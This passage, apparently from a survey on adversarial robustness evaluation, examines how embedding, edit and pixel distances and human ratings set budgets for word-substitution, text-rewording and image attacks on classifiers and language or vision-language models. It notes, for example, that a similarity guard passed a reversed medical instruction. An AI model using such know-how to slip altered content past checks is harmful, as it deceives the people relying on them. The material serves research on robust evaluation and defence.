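- d for each pair of synonyms, which falls to zero once they point the same way;
- max(0, new d − old d) for each pair of words that started out as neighbours, which discourages them from drifting apart.

In counter-fitting, two antonyms with a cosine similarity of 0.8 have a distance of 0.2 and so receive a penalty of 0.8. The method used 12,802 antonym pairs and 31,828 synonym pairs for a vocabulary of about 76,000 words. Afterwards, the nearest neighbours of "expensive" were "costly", "pricy", "overpriced", "pricey" and "afford". On SimLex-999, a set of word pairs that people have rated for similarity, the rank correlation between GloVe's similarities and the ratings rose from 0.41 to 0.58. A stronger set of vectors improved from 0.69 to 0.74, while individual annotators averaged 0.78.

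Counter-fitting left some pairs too close, such as "bride" and "groom", or "breakfast" and "dinner". Mrkšić and colleagues also note that which words should be kept apart depends on the application. For a restaurant search system, they treated "Chinese" and "Indian" as antonyms, because a diner who asks for one does not want the other. Swapping the two words would not matter for a program that only has to recognise whether a sentence is about food.

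### Negated sentences

Sentence encoders can likewise score a sentence as closer to its contradiction or negation than to a paraphrase. In *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations*, Truong, Verspoor and colleagues (2025) used MPNet, a popular encoder, to compare "Global warming is real" with other sentences. Its similarity was 0.81 to "Global warming is a hoax" but only 0.78 to "There is no doubt that global warming is real". Negation can lower the similarity even less in long sentences. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) tested a 44-word sentence about grants. Changing "may be available" to "may very well be available" gave a similarity of 0.96 to the original, while negating the sentence gave 0.98.

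NevIR, a test of search systems, measures this on a larger scale. Each item has two documents that differ only in a negation, and two queries, each of which matches one of the documents. A system has to rank the right document first for both queries. Guessing would succeed 25% of the time, but a system that ignored the negation would prefer the same document both times and always fail. These are some of the results that van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducing NevIR*, reported:

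| System | Both rankings right |
|---|---|
| MPNet | 8.1% |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | 22.6% |
| GritLM-7B, the best encoder tested | 39.0% |
| GPT-4o, reading the texts together | 70.1% |
| o3-mini, reading the texts together | 77.3% |
| People | 100% |

The encoders turn each text into a vector separately and then compare the vectors. The two language models at the bottom of the table read the query and both documents at once and did much better.

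A text encoder can represent negation clearly even when adding "not" hardly changes the similarity score. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) studied text encoders trained to match captions with images and found that adding "not" shifts a vector by 31% of its length, in a fairly consistent direction. Two vectors of length 1 that are 0.31 apart still have a cosine similarity of about 0.95.

More recent encoders also seem to detect negation more easily than some other changes. In *ALEE*, Michail, Psychias and colleagues (2026) altered English sentences in one respect at a time and checked whether 14 encoders placed a translation closer to the original than to the altered version. Negation was consistently the easiest change to detect. The encoders did worse when the alteration swapped who did what to whom, replaced a word with its opposite, or used a more general word, such as "bird" for "penguin".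 Accuracy was also about 15% lower on paragraphs with one altered sentence than on single sentences in one collection, and 16% lower in another.

Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, offers an explanation for the high similarity scores of negated sentences. Reversing an instruction usually changes only a word or two, whereas restating it replaces nearly all of them. Frias measured overlap as the number of words two texts share divided by the number of distinct words across the two. Reversals had an overlap of about 0.72 with the original, and faithful restatements about 0.06. In all 180 comparisons between the two, the reversal moved the embedding less. When Frias compared reversals and restatements with the same overlap, the reversal moved the embedding more in 29 of 36 comparisons, and the two best encoders scored a paraphrase higher than a reversal 79% to 90% of the time.

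This still doesn't make a fixed threshold reliable. The best cut-offs for high-overlap and low-overlap pairs differed by a median of 0.26, and software with a single threshold doesn't account for overlap. Frias also tested a guard in a working system that was supposed to raise an alarm when rewriting changed an instruction's meaning. It missed all 56 such changes. One turned "withhold the study drug" into "administer the study drug", which scored 0.96, and the guard raised an alarm only for scores below 0.60.

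Raising that threshold would not have solved the problem, because the scores for altered instructions (0.83 to 1.00) overlapped with those for faithful rewrites (0.87 to 0.99). The guard's scores were least useful for changes from "must" to "should" and changes to quantities, which include errors like writing 50 mg for 5 mg. The tests were small, with ten pairs per condition, one annotator and only one working system.

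Retraining can help an encoder distinguish a sentence from its negation. Truong and colleagues trained MPNet to place a sentence closer to a hedged version ("I will probably go to school") than to a negated one. Its NevIR score rose from 8.1% to 40.6%, and the similarity between "Global warming is real" and "Global warming is a hoax" fell from 0.81 to 0.39. However, its average score on ordinary search tasks fell from 43.1 to 35.8. Van den Elsen and colleagues trained an encoder on NevIR and found no improvement on queries that exclude something, such as a request for Dutch flowers other than tulips.

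### How loose thresholds made attacks look strong

By 2019, researchers were using word and sentence embeddings to set budgets for attacks on text classifiers. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin and colleagues, 2019) presented TextFooler, which replaces words with supposed synonyms. A replacement must be the same part of speech as the original word and have a counter-fitted vector close enough to that word's vector. Jin and colleagues give the minimum cosine similarity as 0.7, but Morris and colleagues give it as 0.5. A sentence encoder must also rate the altered text as similar enough to the original. The earlier genetic attack, named after its search algorithm, also used counter-fitted vectors to choose replacements.

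Both attacks were claimed to preserve meaning, and both had high reported success rates. Jin and colleagues supported their claim with ratings from two people, who scored each altered text as similar to the original (1), ambiguous (0.5) or dissimilar (0). The average score was 0.91 on sentences from film reviews and 0.86 on SNLI, where a model decides whether one sentence follows from another.

Morris and colleagues thought this question made the attacks look better than they were, because people call two sentences similar when most of the words match. They instead asked raters how strongly they agreed that the changes "preserve the original meaning", from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Ten people rated each example, and the researchers required an average of at least 4 ("agree"). TextFooler averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack 2.70.

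Some of the replacements were plainly not synonyms. TextFooler changed "hardly memorable" to "just memorable" and a "riveting" film to a "baffling" one. In both cases the classifier's prediction changed to match the sentiment of the new word. These changes counted as successful attacks, though the new predictions may have been correct.

The researchers then used human ratings to choose stricter thresholds. They asked people whether replacing one word with another would generally preserve a sentence's meaning, and set the minimum cosine between words at 0.90. Next they generated altered texts at five sentence-similarity thresholds from 0.95 to 0.99 and had people rate 100 texts at each. At 0.98, people on average agreed that the meaning was the same. The stricter attack combined both thresholds with a grammar checker and kept TextFooler's search method. The table shows what happened when the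 two versions attacked BERT on full film reviews (IMDB), business reviews (Yelp) and single sentences from film reviews (MR):

| | IMDB | Yelp | MR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in words | 215 | 152 | 20 |
| Meaning rating, original TextFooler | 3.41 | 3.05 | 3.37 |
| Meaning rating, stricter version | 4.06 | 3.94 | 4.18 |
| Success rate, original TextFooler | 85.0% | 93.2% | 86.6% |
| Success rate, stricter version | 13.9% | 5.3% | 10.6% |
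| Stricter version without the word threshold | 87.1% | 74.6% | 52.9% |
| Stricter version without the sentence threshold | 45.0% | 22.9% | 28.7% |
| Stricter version without the grammar checker | 15.0% | 5.8% | 11.6% |

The last three rows show that the word threshold restricted the attack most and the grammar checker hardly at all. Without the word threshold, the sentence threshold of 0.98 did little to restrain the attack on IMDB, probably because replacing a few words in a 215-word review barely changes its vector. The same threshold restrained the attack more on the 20-word sentences. But length can't be the whole explanation, since the attack also succeeded 69.8% of the time on SNLI, whose texts average eight words.

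In Jin and colleagues' results, the share of words changed explained 94% of the variation in sentence similarity for the classification tasks, and 97% for tasks like SNLI. They took this to mean that both measures were useful for judging how much a text had changed. It is also another sign that the sentence encoder mostly tracked wording and added little to a count of replaced words.

### Search strength and leniency

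TextFooler had reported higher success rates than the genetic attack, including 95.8% against 70.0% on SNLI. The two attacks differed both in how they searched for an altered text and in which texts they allowed, so the comparison could not show which difference mattered. Morris and colleagues ran both search methods under the same restrictions, against BERT on MR:

| Restrictions | TextFooler's search | Genetic search |
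|---|---|---|
| TextFooler's original thresholds | 91.1% | 95.0% |
| Stricter thresholds | 10.6% | 12.0% |

The genetic search was slightly better under both sets of restrictions, though it needed more than 40 times as many queries to the model. TextFooler had looked stronger because its restrictions were looser. Switching the search method changed the success rate by at most four percentage points, while adjusting the thresholds changed it by more than 80.

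An attack's success rate depends on both how well the attack searches and how many texts the distance measure allows. Loosening the threshold only adds allowed texts, so a sufficiently thorough search will succeed at least as often. Success rates can be used to compare search strength only if the restrictions are the same, and a lower rate under stricter restrictions does not show that the model has become more robust.

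Removing invalid examples does not explain the whole fall in attack success on MR from 86.6% to 10.6%. Morris and colleagues asked whether the meaning was the same, which is a stricter requirement than keeping the correct label. Jin and colleagues had people classify the texts, and on MR the label stayed the same in 92% of cases. If that figure held for the attack on BERT, the success rate would be about 80% when counting only examples that kept their label, although the 92% comes from only 100 altered sentences, two raters and an attack on a different classifier. A stricter threshold also rejects valid rewordings that the encoder places far from the original.

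*PSF-Med* (2026) describes this second drawback in a test that rewords questions about medical images. The test keeps only rewordings whose cosine similarity to the original question is at least 0.90. Rewordings that use negation were farthest from the originals and changed the models' answers most often, 39.4% of the time, so a stricter threshold would have removed more of the cases on which the models fail.

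### Rewordings with a similarity of 0.93

Language models now often grade other models' answers. Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, wrote four rewordings of each set of grading instructions and gave all five versions to five models, across 12 datasets. The rewordings had an average cosine similarity of 0.93, measured with a sentence encoder. If the rewordings left the grading task unchanged, a model should give an answer the same grade under every version.

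The researchers measured consistency with κ (kappa), which corrects for agreement by chance:

> κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two sets of grades match on 80% of the answers and would match on 50% by chance, κ is 0.6. Repeating the same instructions five times gave a κ of 0.89, and rewording them lowered it to 0.24. The 0.24 depends on how the results are averaged, since the paper's own breakdown by type of judgment averages 0.40, but both values are far below 0.89.

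One possible explanation is that the models are fragile. The best evidence is that ten people who graded 650 items with the same reworded instructions reached a κ of 0.80. *perturber* (2026) found a similar weakness in models that answer multiple-choice science questions. Its edits resemble accidental changes that real users might make, and they leave the answer options and the correct answer untouched. In the examples it gives, a separate language model judged the edited question equivalent to the original, yet the tested model's answer changed from right to wrong. Swapping easily confused words hardly affected any model's overall accuracy, but it changed around fifty of each model's answers. Some of these changes may come from the scoring, because the test ranks the answer options, the method that Hua and colleagues blamed for much of the sensitivity to prompt format.

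The other explanation is that a similarity of 0.93 does not guarantee the same task. In one set of instructions, the criterion is whether a reply is "understandable", while in the rewording it is whether the reply is "clear and easy to comprehend". A dense but correct explanation could meet the first criterion and fail the second. People who compared the instructions rated them 76 out of 100 on average for requiring the same task, which is high but leaves room for real differences. Instructions with more definite criteria also produced steadier results. The average κ was 0.69 for judging whether an answer followed from the supplied evidence, but 0.28 for rating the general quality of a reply from 1 to 10. Part of that gap arises because this form of κ counts a 7 and an 8 as a complete disagreement.

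The similarity scores did not help to tell safe rewordings from risky ones. Their correlation with agreement was −0.11, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Nearly all the scores lay between 0.92 and 0.95, which was too little variation to predict much, and a wider range might have shown a stronger relationship. But agreement (κ) ranged from 0.0 to 0.7 within this band, so an evaluator who accepted every rewording above 0.92 would have learned almost nothing about which ones to trust.

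Both explanations are probably right. The human graders were much more consistent than the models, which suggests that the models are fragile, and the score could not detect a change in the grading standard. The experiment does not show how much each contributed. To measure that, people would have to decide the correct grade separately for each wording, so that a model would not lose credit for responding to a real difference.

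Subasic and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to almost zero. At 0.7, a common setting, repeating exactly the same instructions gave a κ of only 0.39, about as low as the average after rewording. Inconsistent grades didn't always change the ranking of the models being graded. Rewording changed 43% of the ranking positions when the task was to judge whether answers were correct, but none in one test of general dialogue quality.

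### Budgets for a model's input vectors

A language model starts by replacing each token with a vector from a table. Researchers can perturb these vectors directly, without changing any text, as they do in continuous adversarial training. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) defines the budget as ‖δᵢ‖₂ ≤ ε, where δᵢ is the change to the i-th input vector. This is appealing because vectors, like pixel values, can change by any amount, whereas text can only change by whole tokens.

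The limit ε is hard to interpret by itself because token vectors differ in length between models. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) therefore sets ε to 5%, 7.5% or 10% of the average length of GPT-2 Small's token vectors. For a token vector of average length, a 10% change leaves a cosine similarity of at least 0.995 with the original. The limit applies to each token separately, so the total L2 change to a 100-token text can be ten times ε.

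A small change to a token's embedding usually doesn't correspond to any change in the text. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) measured the L∞ distance from each of the 30,522 token vectors in BERT-tiny, a very small language model, to its nearest neighbour. The median was 0.106 and the minimum 0.030. The paper's perturbation budget is 0.001, a thirtieth of the smallest distance, so the region around each token contains no other token. A proof for that region covers infinitely many vectors, but the original text is the only text it covers. The paper says that it addresses continuous perturbations rather than word substitutions.

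An image with slightly altered pixels is still an image in which a person can name the object, but nobody can read a vector that lies between two tokens. The reference judge therefore cannot decide the vector's correct answer. The evaluator assigns it the original answer by convention, so calling the change answer-preserving would have no clear meaning.

A budget small enough to exclude all other texts has the advantage that requiring the same output throughout the region cannot force the model to give a wrong answer to another text. A large enough budget would include neighbouring tokens, which may have opposite meanings. With vectors like GloVe's, for example, the nearest word to "east" is "west".

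If no vector within the budget causes an error, then no text whose vectors lie within the budget does either. Inferring robustness to all vectors from tests on text is much harder. *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (2026) uses a linear approximation to calculate how densely the tested texts must fill a region before finding no errors supports a claim about the whole region. If every point in a slightly smaller region is within one-tenth of the budget from some tested text, finding no error supports a claim of robustness at 80% of the budget. BERT-tiny's vocabulary is far too sparse for this, since each region holds a single token.

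The budget also poorly reflects the limits on real attackers. An attacker who can only type text cannot submit a vector that matches no token, while one who runs an open-weight model can edit its vectors directly and has no reason to stay within ε. Researchers can still use ε as a training setting without interpreting it in terms of meaning, by trying several values and keeping the one that makes the model most robust to changes in actual text.

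## Asking people how much has changed

Pixel norms, edit distance and embedding distance are all proxies for human judgment, but evaluators can also ask people directly how much an input has changed. Which perturbations pass then depends on the question asked, whether raters see the original, how long they can look, how many people judge each input, and how many of them must agree.

### Which question to ask

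Most people would rate "The landlord will return the deposit" and "The landlord will keep the deposit" as very similar, since both concern the same landlord and the same money, but would say that the second doesn't preserve the meaning of the first. To judge similarity, people weigh everything the sentences share against everything that differs, so one difference in ten might lower the score by a tenth, even though a single difference is enough to change the meaning. This fits TextFooler's high ratings for similarity and low ratings for preserving meaning. Asking people for the label can give yet another result, because the label depends on the task.

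Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, asked 378 people several questions about nine attacks that replace words in film and business reviews. They ran the attacks and kept the altered reviews that fooled a sentiment classifier. The papers that introduced these attacks had used at most six raters each.

Each participant first read five altered and five unaltered reviews, one at a time and never two versions of the same review. They marked each one as positive or negative, and said whether a person had written it or a computer had altered it. Later they saw four more altered reviews beside the originals and rated whether the meaning survived, from 1 (no) to 4 (yes). These are the overall results and those for four of the attacks:

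| Reviews | Given the original label | Judged computer-altered | Meaning kept (1–4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 88.8% | 21.4% | – |
| All nine attacks | 71.9% | 60.3% | 2.11 |
| Kuleshov | 86.8% | 63.9% | 2.09 |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 65.5% | 2.09 |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% | 2.47 |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 55.9% | 1.7 |

The Kuleshov and PWWS attacks have the same rating for meaning, but people gave the original label to many more of the Kuleshov reviews. People found the CLARE reviews less suspicious than those from the other three attacks in the table, but gave them the original label by far the least often. CLARE uses a language model to pick words that fit the sentence, and a word can fit well while reversing the review's verdict.

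Participants did not give the original label to 28.1% of the altered reviews, but the attacks did not necessarily change the correct answer in all of these, since people also disagreed with the dataset's label on 11.2% of the unaltered reviews. With only two answer options, the results also don't show whether an attack reversed a review's sentiment or garbled it. To produce the 28.1%, about 22% of the altered reviews would have to be invalid if every harmful change reversed the sentiment, or about 44% if every harmful change left readers guessing. An "I can't tell" option would have helped to separate the two cases.

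Dyrmishi and colleagues also found that reviews with more altered words aroused more suspicion, read less clearly and kept less of the original meaning. But the amount of change did not correlate significantly with whether people gave the original label. Limiting the number of replaced words may therefore make altered text look more natural without making the original label more likely to still apply. They tested only for linear relationships, and no review was longer than 50 words, so the result does not rule out a nonlinear relationship or one that appears in longer texts.

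Showing the original can change the result too. Participants who read only the reviews altered by CLARE found grammatical errors in 53.8% of them, the highest rate for any attack. When participants saw the altered reviews beside the originals, they said that CLARE had added errors to only 16.4%, the lowest rate. BERT-Attack went from the lowest rate (23.7%) to the highest (55.4%). The two parts of the study used different reviews, so the figures are not strictly comparable. But online reviews already contain plenty of errors, and raters need the original to know which ones the attack added. When raters are asked about the label, it is safer to hide the original, because someone who has just read a clear, favourable review may read the same opinion into a garbled version.

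### Synonyms in the wrong sense

Many replacements that attacks treat as synonyms are not synonyms in context. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (Chiang and Lee, 2022) checked them against WordNet, a dictionary database that groups synonyms by sense. In "I highly recommend it", the verb means to express a good opinion, and WordNet lists "commend" as a synonym. When a travel agent recommends staying at home, the verb has a different sense, for which WordNet lists "urge" and "advocate". The PWWS attack takes its replacements from WordNet without working out which sense applies. Of 26,600 words that it replaced in news stories, 20.2% received a synonym in the right sense and 75.4% received a synonym in the wrong one.

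Attacks that choose replacements by embedding distance have even fewer synonyms to pick from. Chiang and Lee found an average of 0.22 synonyms in the right sense and 1.01 in the wrong sense among a word's 30 nearest neighbours in the counter-fitted vectors. About 27 of the 30 were not synonyms, opposites or other forms of the word.

Stricter thresholds cause a different problem. A higher minimum cosine favours other forms of the same word, such as "recommends" for "recommend", because their vectors tend to be closer than those of true synonyms. The stricter version of TextFooler that Morris and colleagues built often made such swaps, which keep the meaning but break the grammar, and its grammar checker missed many of them. When Chiang and Lee deliberately put an average of 4.37 verbs per text into the wrong form, the checker reported an average of only 0.97 errors.

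A word swap that fails the dictionary check can still preserve the text's label. Three-quarters of PWWS's replacements had the wrong sense, yet participants in Dyrmishi and colleagues' study gave the original label to three-quarters of the reviews PWWS had altered. The two studies used different texts, but both figures can hold because a review can contain several odd words and still be clearly favourable. The dictionary check also relied on software to guess the sense of each original word, and some of those guesses were probably wrong.

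### How many raters must agree

People can also decide which perturbed inputs enter a benchmark. In *Adversarial GLUE*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) attacked models on five language tasks. Five crowdworkers labelled each altered text that reached them, and the researchers kept it only if at least four chose the original label. To qualify, workers had to label at least 85% of 20 ordinary examples correctly.

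The paper reports that around 90% of the altered texts either changed the meaning or misled the annotators. *Human-in-the-Loop Generation of Adversarial Texts* (2024), which describes how to build such a benchmark for Tibetan, repeats the figure as a reason to employ human raters. But people never saw most of the rejected texts. Software had already removed those that failed to fool all three of the models used to build the benchmark, and those in which more than 15% of the words had changed. Neither test shows that the correct answer changed. For attacks on individual words, the paper's own breakdown gives these averages:

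| Task | Removed by software | Removed by people | Share that people rejected of those they saw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the review favourable? (SST-2) | 77.6% | 12.0% | 53% |
| Does one sentence follow from another? (RTE) | 77.4% | 13.1% | 58% |
| Do two questions ask the same thing? (QQP) | 84.7% | 10.3% | 68% |
| Does the sentence answer the question? (QNLI) | 82.1% | 12.5% | 70% |
| Does a sentence follow from, contradict or leave open another? (MNLI) | 80.8% | 13.6% | 71% |

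People therefore rejected 53% to 71% of the texts they judged, which is high but well short of 90%. In every task, they rejected more texts because they disagreed with one another than because they agreed on a new label.

The overall rate also combines attacks with very different rates. On film reviews, the researchers removed about 90% of the successful examples from both TextFooler and TextBugger, which inserts typing errors. But people rejected 63% of the TextFooler examples they saw and only 22% of the TextBugger ones. If people had rejected TextFooler's other examples at the same rate, its success rate would have fallen from 95% to about 35%, compared with the 9% the paper reports after all the filtering. The 35% is a rough estimate, because examples that fool several models may be more likely than others to have a new correct answer.

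Some of the rejected texts were probably fine, since raters make mistakes on ordinary text too. On unaltered MNLI examples, the qualified workers averaged 80.4%. If five such workers err independently, the chance that at least four are right is:

> 0.804⁵ + 5 × 0.804⁴ × 0.196 ≈ 0.75

A quarter of valid examples would then fail the filter. Requiring all five workers to be right would reject two-thirds. Raters tend to get the same hard examples wrong, so the real losses may be smaller. *Human-in-the-Loop Generation of Adversarial Texts* requires unanimity on a rating instead of a label, with every annotator scoring a text's acceptability at 4 or 5. Strict rules keep out invalid examples, but they also remove valid ones that people find difficult, which makes the benchmark easier. An evaluator could measure this loss by sending some unaltered texts through the same filter.

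### How long people may look

People's answers about images can depend on viewing time. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) showed photographs to 38 people for 63 to 71 milliseconds each, followed by random patterns that interrupted further processing. Participants chose between two classes, such as cat and dog. The researchers had perturbed some of the photographs by 32/255 in L∞ to make ten networks assign them to the other class. As a control, they added the same perturbations upside down, which kept their size but broke their alignment with the picture.

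People made more errors with the upright perturbations than with the upside-down ones, so noise alone does not explain the effect. Of the 35 people who sorted cats and dogs, 22 did worse with the upright version. In another test, participants had to choose between two wrong answers, such as "cat" or "dog" for an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog". They picked the targeted class more often than chance.

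Viewers with unlimited time generally still saw the original object, and Elsayed and colleagues treated their answer as correct. By that standard, the perturbations had not changed the correct answer, and the hurried viewers were wrong. If the hurried viewers' answers had been the standard, some of the same images would have counted as invalid. The researchers add that fooling people with unlimited time would raise a harder problem, because asking people for a label could no longer establish what the image shows.

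According to *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023), small-norm perturbations generated by networks trained to be robust can strongly change the category that people report. Perturbations from ordinary networks did not have this effect. The paper calls its estimates lower bounds because the networks are imperfect models of human vision and may miss other perturbations that would work.

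A human study is evidence only about the perturbations that participants saw. People may correctly label every image from one attack but misread other images within the same perturbation budget. An evaluator who moves from an ordinary classifier to a robust one should repeat the human study, because perturbations that fool the robust model may be more likely to change what people see.

### Images that look tampered with

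People can recognise an object and still notice that something is wrong with the picture. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared four attacks on models that describe images, all with an L∞ budget of 16/255. Ten participants each saw ten images from every attack. The researchers told them that exactly half of the 40 images were perturbed, although all of them were, and asked them to pick the 20 most suspicious.

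| Attack | Average change per pixel value | Picked as perturbed |
|---|---|---|
| AnyAttack | 0.054 | 84% |
| SSA-CWA | 0.059 | 54% |
| M-Attack-V2 | 0.038 | 32% |
| M-Attack | 0.030 | 30% |

Everyone picked half the images, so the four rates must average 50%. They therefore rank the attacks but don't measure how often people would notice any of them in ordinary use. The ranking does show that perturbations with the same L∞ budget can differ greatly in how suspicious they look. The average size of the change doesn't fully explain the ranking either, since SSA-CWA changed the images more than AnyAttack did but drew much less suspicion.

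In a separate test, people saw 25 clean images and 25 perturbed by M-Attack-V2, and labeled each as clean or perturbed. They caught 42% of the perturbed images at 16/255 and 27.4% at 8/255. Zhao and colleagues conclude that 58% pass the human check at the larger budget. But participants could often tell the difference at that budget. They were reluctant to call an image perturbed and wrongly flagged only 2% of the clean ones, so they were right 70% of the time overall, compared with 50% for guessing.

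Some attacks recolour or redraw a picture with no norm limit, so their designers cannot cite a small pixel distance as evidence that it still looks natural. For *SCOOTER*, a protocol for testing such attacks with human raters, Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) collected about 34,600 ratings from 346 participants. Each person rated 50 real photographs and 50 images altered by one of six attacks, from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real), without the originals alongside. Participants first had to pass tests of colour vision and comprehension, and the researchers excluded anyone who failed at least two of six attention checks.

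An ordinary significance test would not suit this purpose, because a study can fail to find a difference simply by having too little data. Fazlija and colleagues instead required positive evidence that the average ratings of real and altered images differed by no more than 0.2. All six attacks failed:

| Attack | Method | Real images | Altered images | Gap | Success against the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
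| AdvPP | Redraws | 0.59 | −0.52 | 1.11 | 8.1% |
| ACA | Redraws | 0.72 | −1.16 | 1.87 | 42.8% |
| SemAdv | Recolours | 0.92 | −1.06 | 1.98 | 14.2% |
| DiffAttack | Redraws | 1.00 | −1.39 | 2.39 | 45.2% |
| cAdv | Recolours | 0.92 | −1.67 | 2.59 | 30.8% |
| NCF | Recolours | 1.03 | −1.69 | 2.72 | 92.2% |

NCF fooled the classifier most often, but it fooled people least often. Participants rated the images only for suspicion and did not name the objects, so an obviously recoloured image may still have kept its correct label.

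Automatic scores ranked the attacks in almost the reverse order from people. Across eight measures combined, NCF came first, and AdvPP and ACA came last. Part of the reversal may be due to the number of images. One of the eight measures, the Fréchet distance, compares a collection of altered images with a collection of real ones, and it tends to be larger for small collections. NCF supplied about 2,700 images and AdvPP only about 240. SemAdv and AdvPP scored best on kernel distance, which is less sensitive to collection size, much as they did with people. Comparing each altered image with its own original avoids the problem, but Fazlija and colleagues tried 15 such scores, and even the best rarely had a correlation above 0.3 with human ratings.

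### A language model as the judge

A *SCOOTER* study of one attack costs about £215, while GPT-4o, released in 2024, could rate a full set of 2,966 images for about $4.90. When Fazlija and colleagues gave GPT-4o the same task as their participants, it correctly identified 96% of the real images and 89% to 95% of the altered images from four attacks, but only 61% of those from ACA and 29% of those from AdvPP. People rated AdvPP's images as modified on average (−0.52), while GPT-4o rated them as real (+0.50). The researchers recommend the model only for a first screening. A newer model might do better, but it would need the same comparison with people.

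Those figures concern whether an image looks altered. Evaluators also use language models to judge whether two texts call for the same answer, as Romanou and colleagues did for most of their reworded questions. The judge may make the same mistakes as the tested model, which would make the tested model look more robust than it is. If both models misread a harmless rewording as a different question, the judge discards the example as invalid, so the tested model's wrong answer isn't counted. If both miss a rewording that does change the answer, the judge approves the example and the tested model gets credit for repeating an answer that is now wrong.

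A judge's overall accuracy does not reveal this bias. For example, the tested model might fail 40 of 100 valid rewordings. A judge with shared blind spots might wrongly reject 20 of those 40 and only 3 of the other 60. The remaining 77 rewordings would include 20 failures, so the measured failure rate would be 26% instead of 40%. A judge that wrongly rejected 23 rewordings at random would be just as accurate, but the measured rate would stay near 40%. Evaluators can detect the bias by having people check the judge's decisions separately for inputs the tested model passed and inputs it failed.

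Using a judge from a different developer may reduce the overlap, though models trained on similar data can still make similar mistakes. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, GPT-6.1 Sol is both one of the attacked models and the judge of whether attacks succeeded. The risk is smaller there because the judge assesses written replies. If it instead judged whether a perturbed image still showed the same thing, a perturbation that misled it as the attacked model could also mislead it as the judge.

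### What ratings cannot supply

Human ratings from different tasks do not share a unit, so a 2.11 on a four-point scale for meaning has no equivalent on a five-point scale for suspicion. Even within one study, people can use the same scale differently. In *SCOOTER*, real photographs from the same collection averaged 1.03 when people saw them among NCF's conspicuous recolourings, but 0.59 among AdvPP's subtler alterations. Raters who struggled to spot the altered images probably became more suspicious of the real ones.

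People are also too slow to guide an attack. *SCOOTER* participants needed about 18 minutes for 106 images, or ten seconds each. At that speed, getting one person's judgment on each of a million candidates would take about 2,800 hours and cost £25,000 at the study's rate of £9 an hour. Hiring more people would not fully solve this, because many attacks use the result for one candidate to choose the next. Evaluators therefore usually let software search within some distance of the original, and ask people to check only what it finds.

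The checked success rate counts an error as a success only if the perturbation preserves the correct answer. Suppose an attack causes errors on 90 of 100 inputs that the model first got right, and people reject 60 of the 90 altered versions as invalid. The checked success rate is then 30%. But the attack stopped searching once it found an error, so it may have missed valid perturbations that also cause errors for some of those 60 inputs. A better search could therefore raise the checked rate without any change to the model.

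## Why a mismatched distance forces one of two errors

*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) argues that, under the distances in common use, no budget is both small enough to keep every correct answer the same and large enough to include the harmless changes. If so, choosing the budget well can't replace having people remove invalid examples after an attack has found them.

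Let f(x) be the model's output and O(x) the reference judge's answer. The judge may also decide that an input has no answer, as with a scribble that is not a digit, and ⊥ stands for that verdict. Suppose that the model is right about the original, so f(x) = O(x), and that x′ lies within the budget. The model can then make two kinds of error on x′:

> Over-sensitivity: f(x′) ≠ f(x), although O(x′) = O(x).
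>
> Over-invariance: f(x′) = f(x), although O(x′) ≠ O(x) and O(x′) ≠ ⊥.

A standard evaluation counts every change of output as over-sensitivity, so an evaluator rewards over-invariance wherever the answer has changed.

A model that gives the same output for every input is the extreme case. Jacobsen and colleagues point out that such a model is never over-sensitive, because no perturbation can change its output, but it is wrong about every input that needs a different answer.

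They also built a classifier that makes both errors because it ignores 10 of its 500 input coordinates. Its task is to say which of two spheres, of radius 1 and 1.3, a point lies on, and it decides by measuring the point's distance from the centre in the remaining coordinates. It is nearly always right on ordinary test points. But an attacker can move a point around the outer sphere until much of its distance from the centre lies in the ignored coordinates, and the classifier then wrongly calls it an inner point. An attacker can also push an inner point out to the outer sphere along the ignored coordinates, and the classifier still calls it an inner point.

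### The argument, with points on a line

Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned with the judge if every input with the same answer as x is nearer to x than every input with a different answer:

> If O(x₁) = O(x) and O(x₂) ≠ O(x), then d(x, x₁) < d(x, x₂).

This has to hold for every x, x₁ and x₂. They also define ε*(x), the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the answer to another valid one:

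> ε*(x) = min { d(x, x′) : O(x′) ≠ O(x) and O(x′) ≠ ⊥ }

Suppose the inputs are whole numbers, the correct answer is A for every number up to 2 and B from 3 upwards, and the original input is 0. Here are three altered inputs:

| Altered input | Distance from 0 | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | A |
| 3 | 3 | B |
| −5 | 5 | A |

The nearest input with a different answer is 3, so ε*(0) = 3. The distance is misaligned because −5 has the same answer as 0 but is farther from 0 than 3 is.

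With a budget of 2, the evaluator tests the numbers from −2 to 2, where the correct answer is always A. A model can pass this test and still wrongly answer B at −5. With a budget of 5, the test includes −5, but it also includes 3, 4 and 5. The test requires A at those three numbers, where the correct answer is B, so a model that answers correctly on every number fails.

The general argument has the same steps:

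1. The distance is misaligned at x. Some harmless change x₁ is therefore at least as far from x as x₂, the nearest input with a different answer.
2. A budget below ε*(x) excludes x₁, so a model can be robust within the budget and still be over-sensitive at x₁.
3. A budget of ε*(x) or more includes x₂. A model that keeps its output throughout the budget gives x₂ the old answer, so it is over-invariant.

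Every budget is either below ε*(x) or not, so no choice of ε avoids both errors. The tennis-ball photograph is an example for L2, and "The drug is safe" is one for edit distance, since reversing it to "The drug is unsafe" takes fewer edits than rewording it as "The medicine is safe".

### A perfect distance would solve the task

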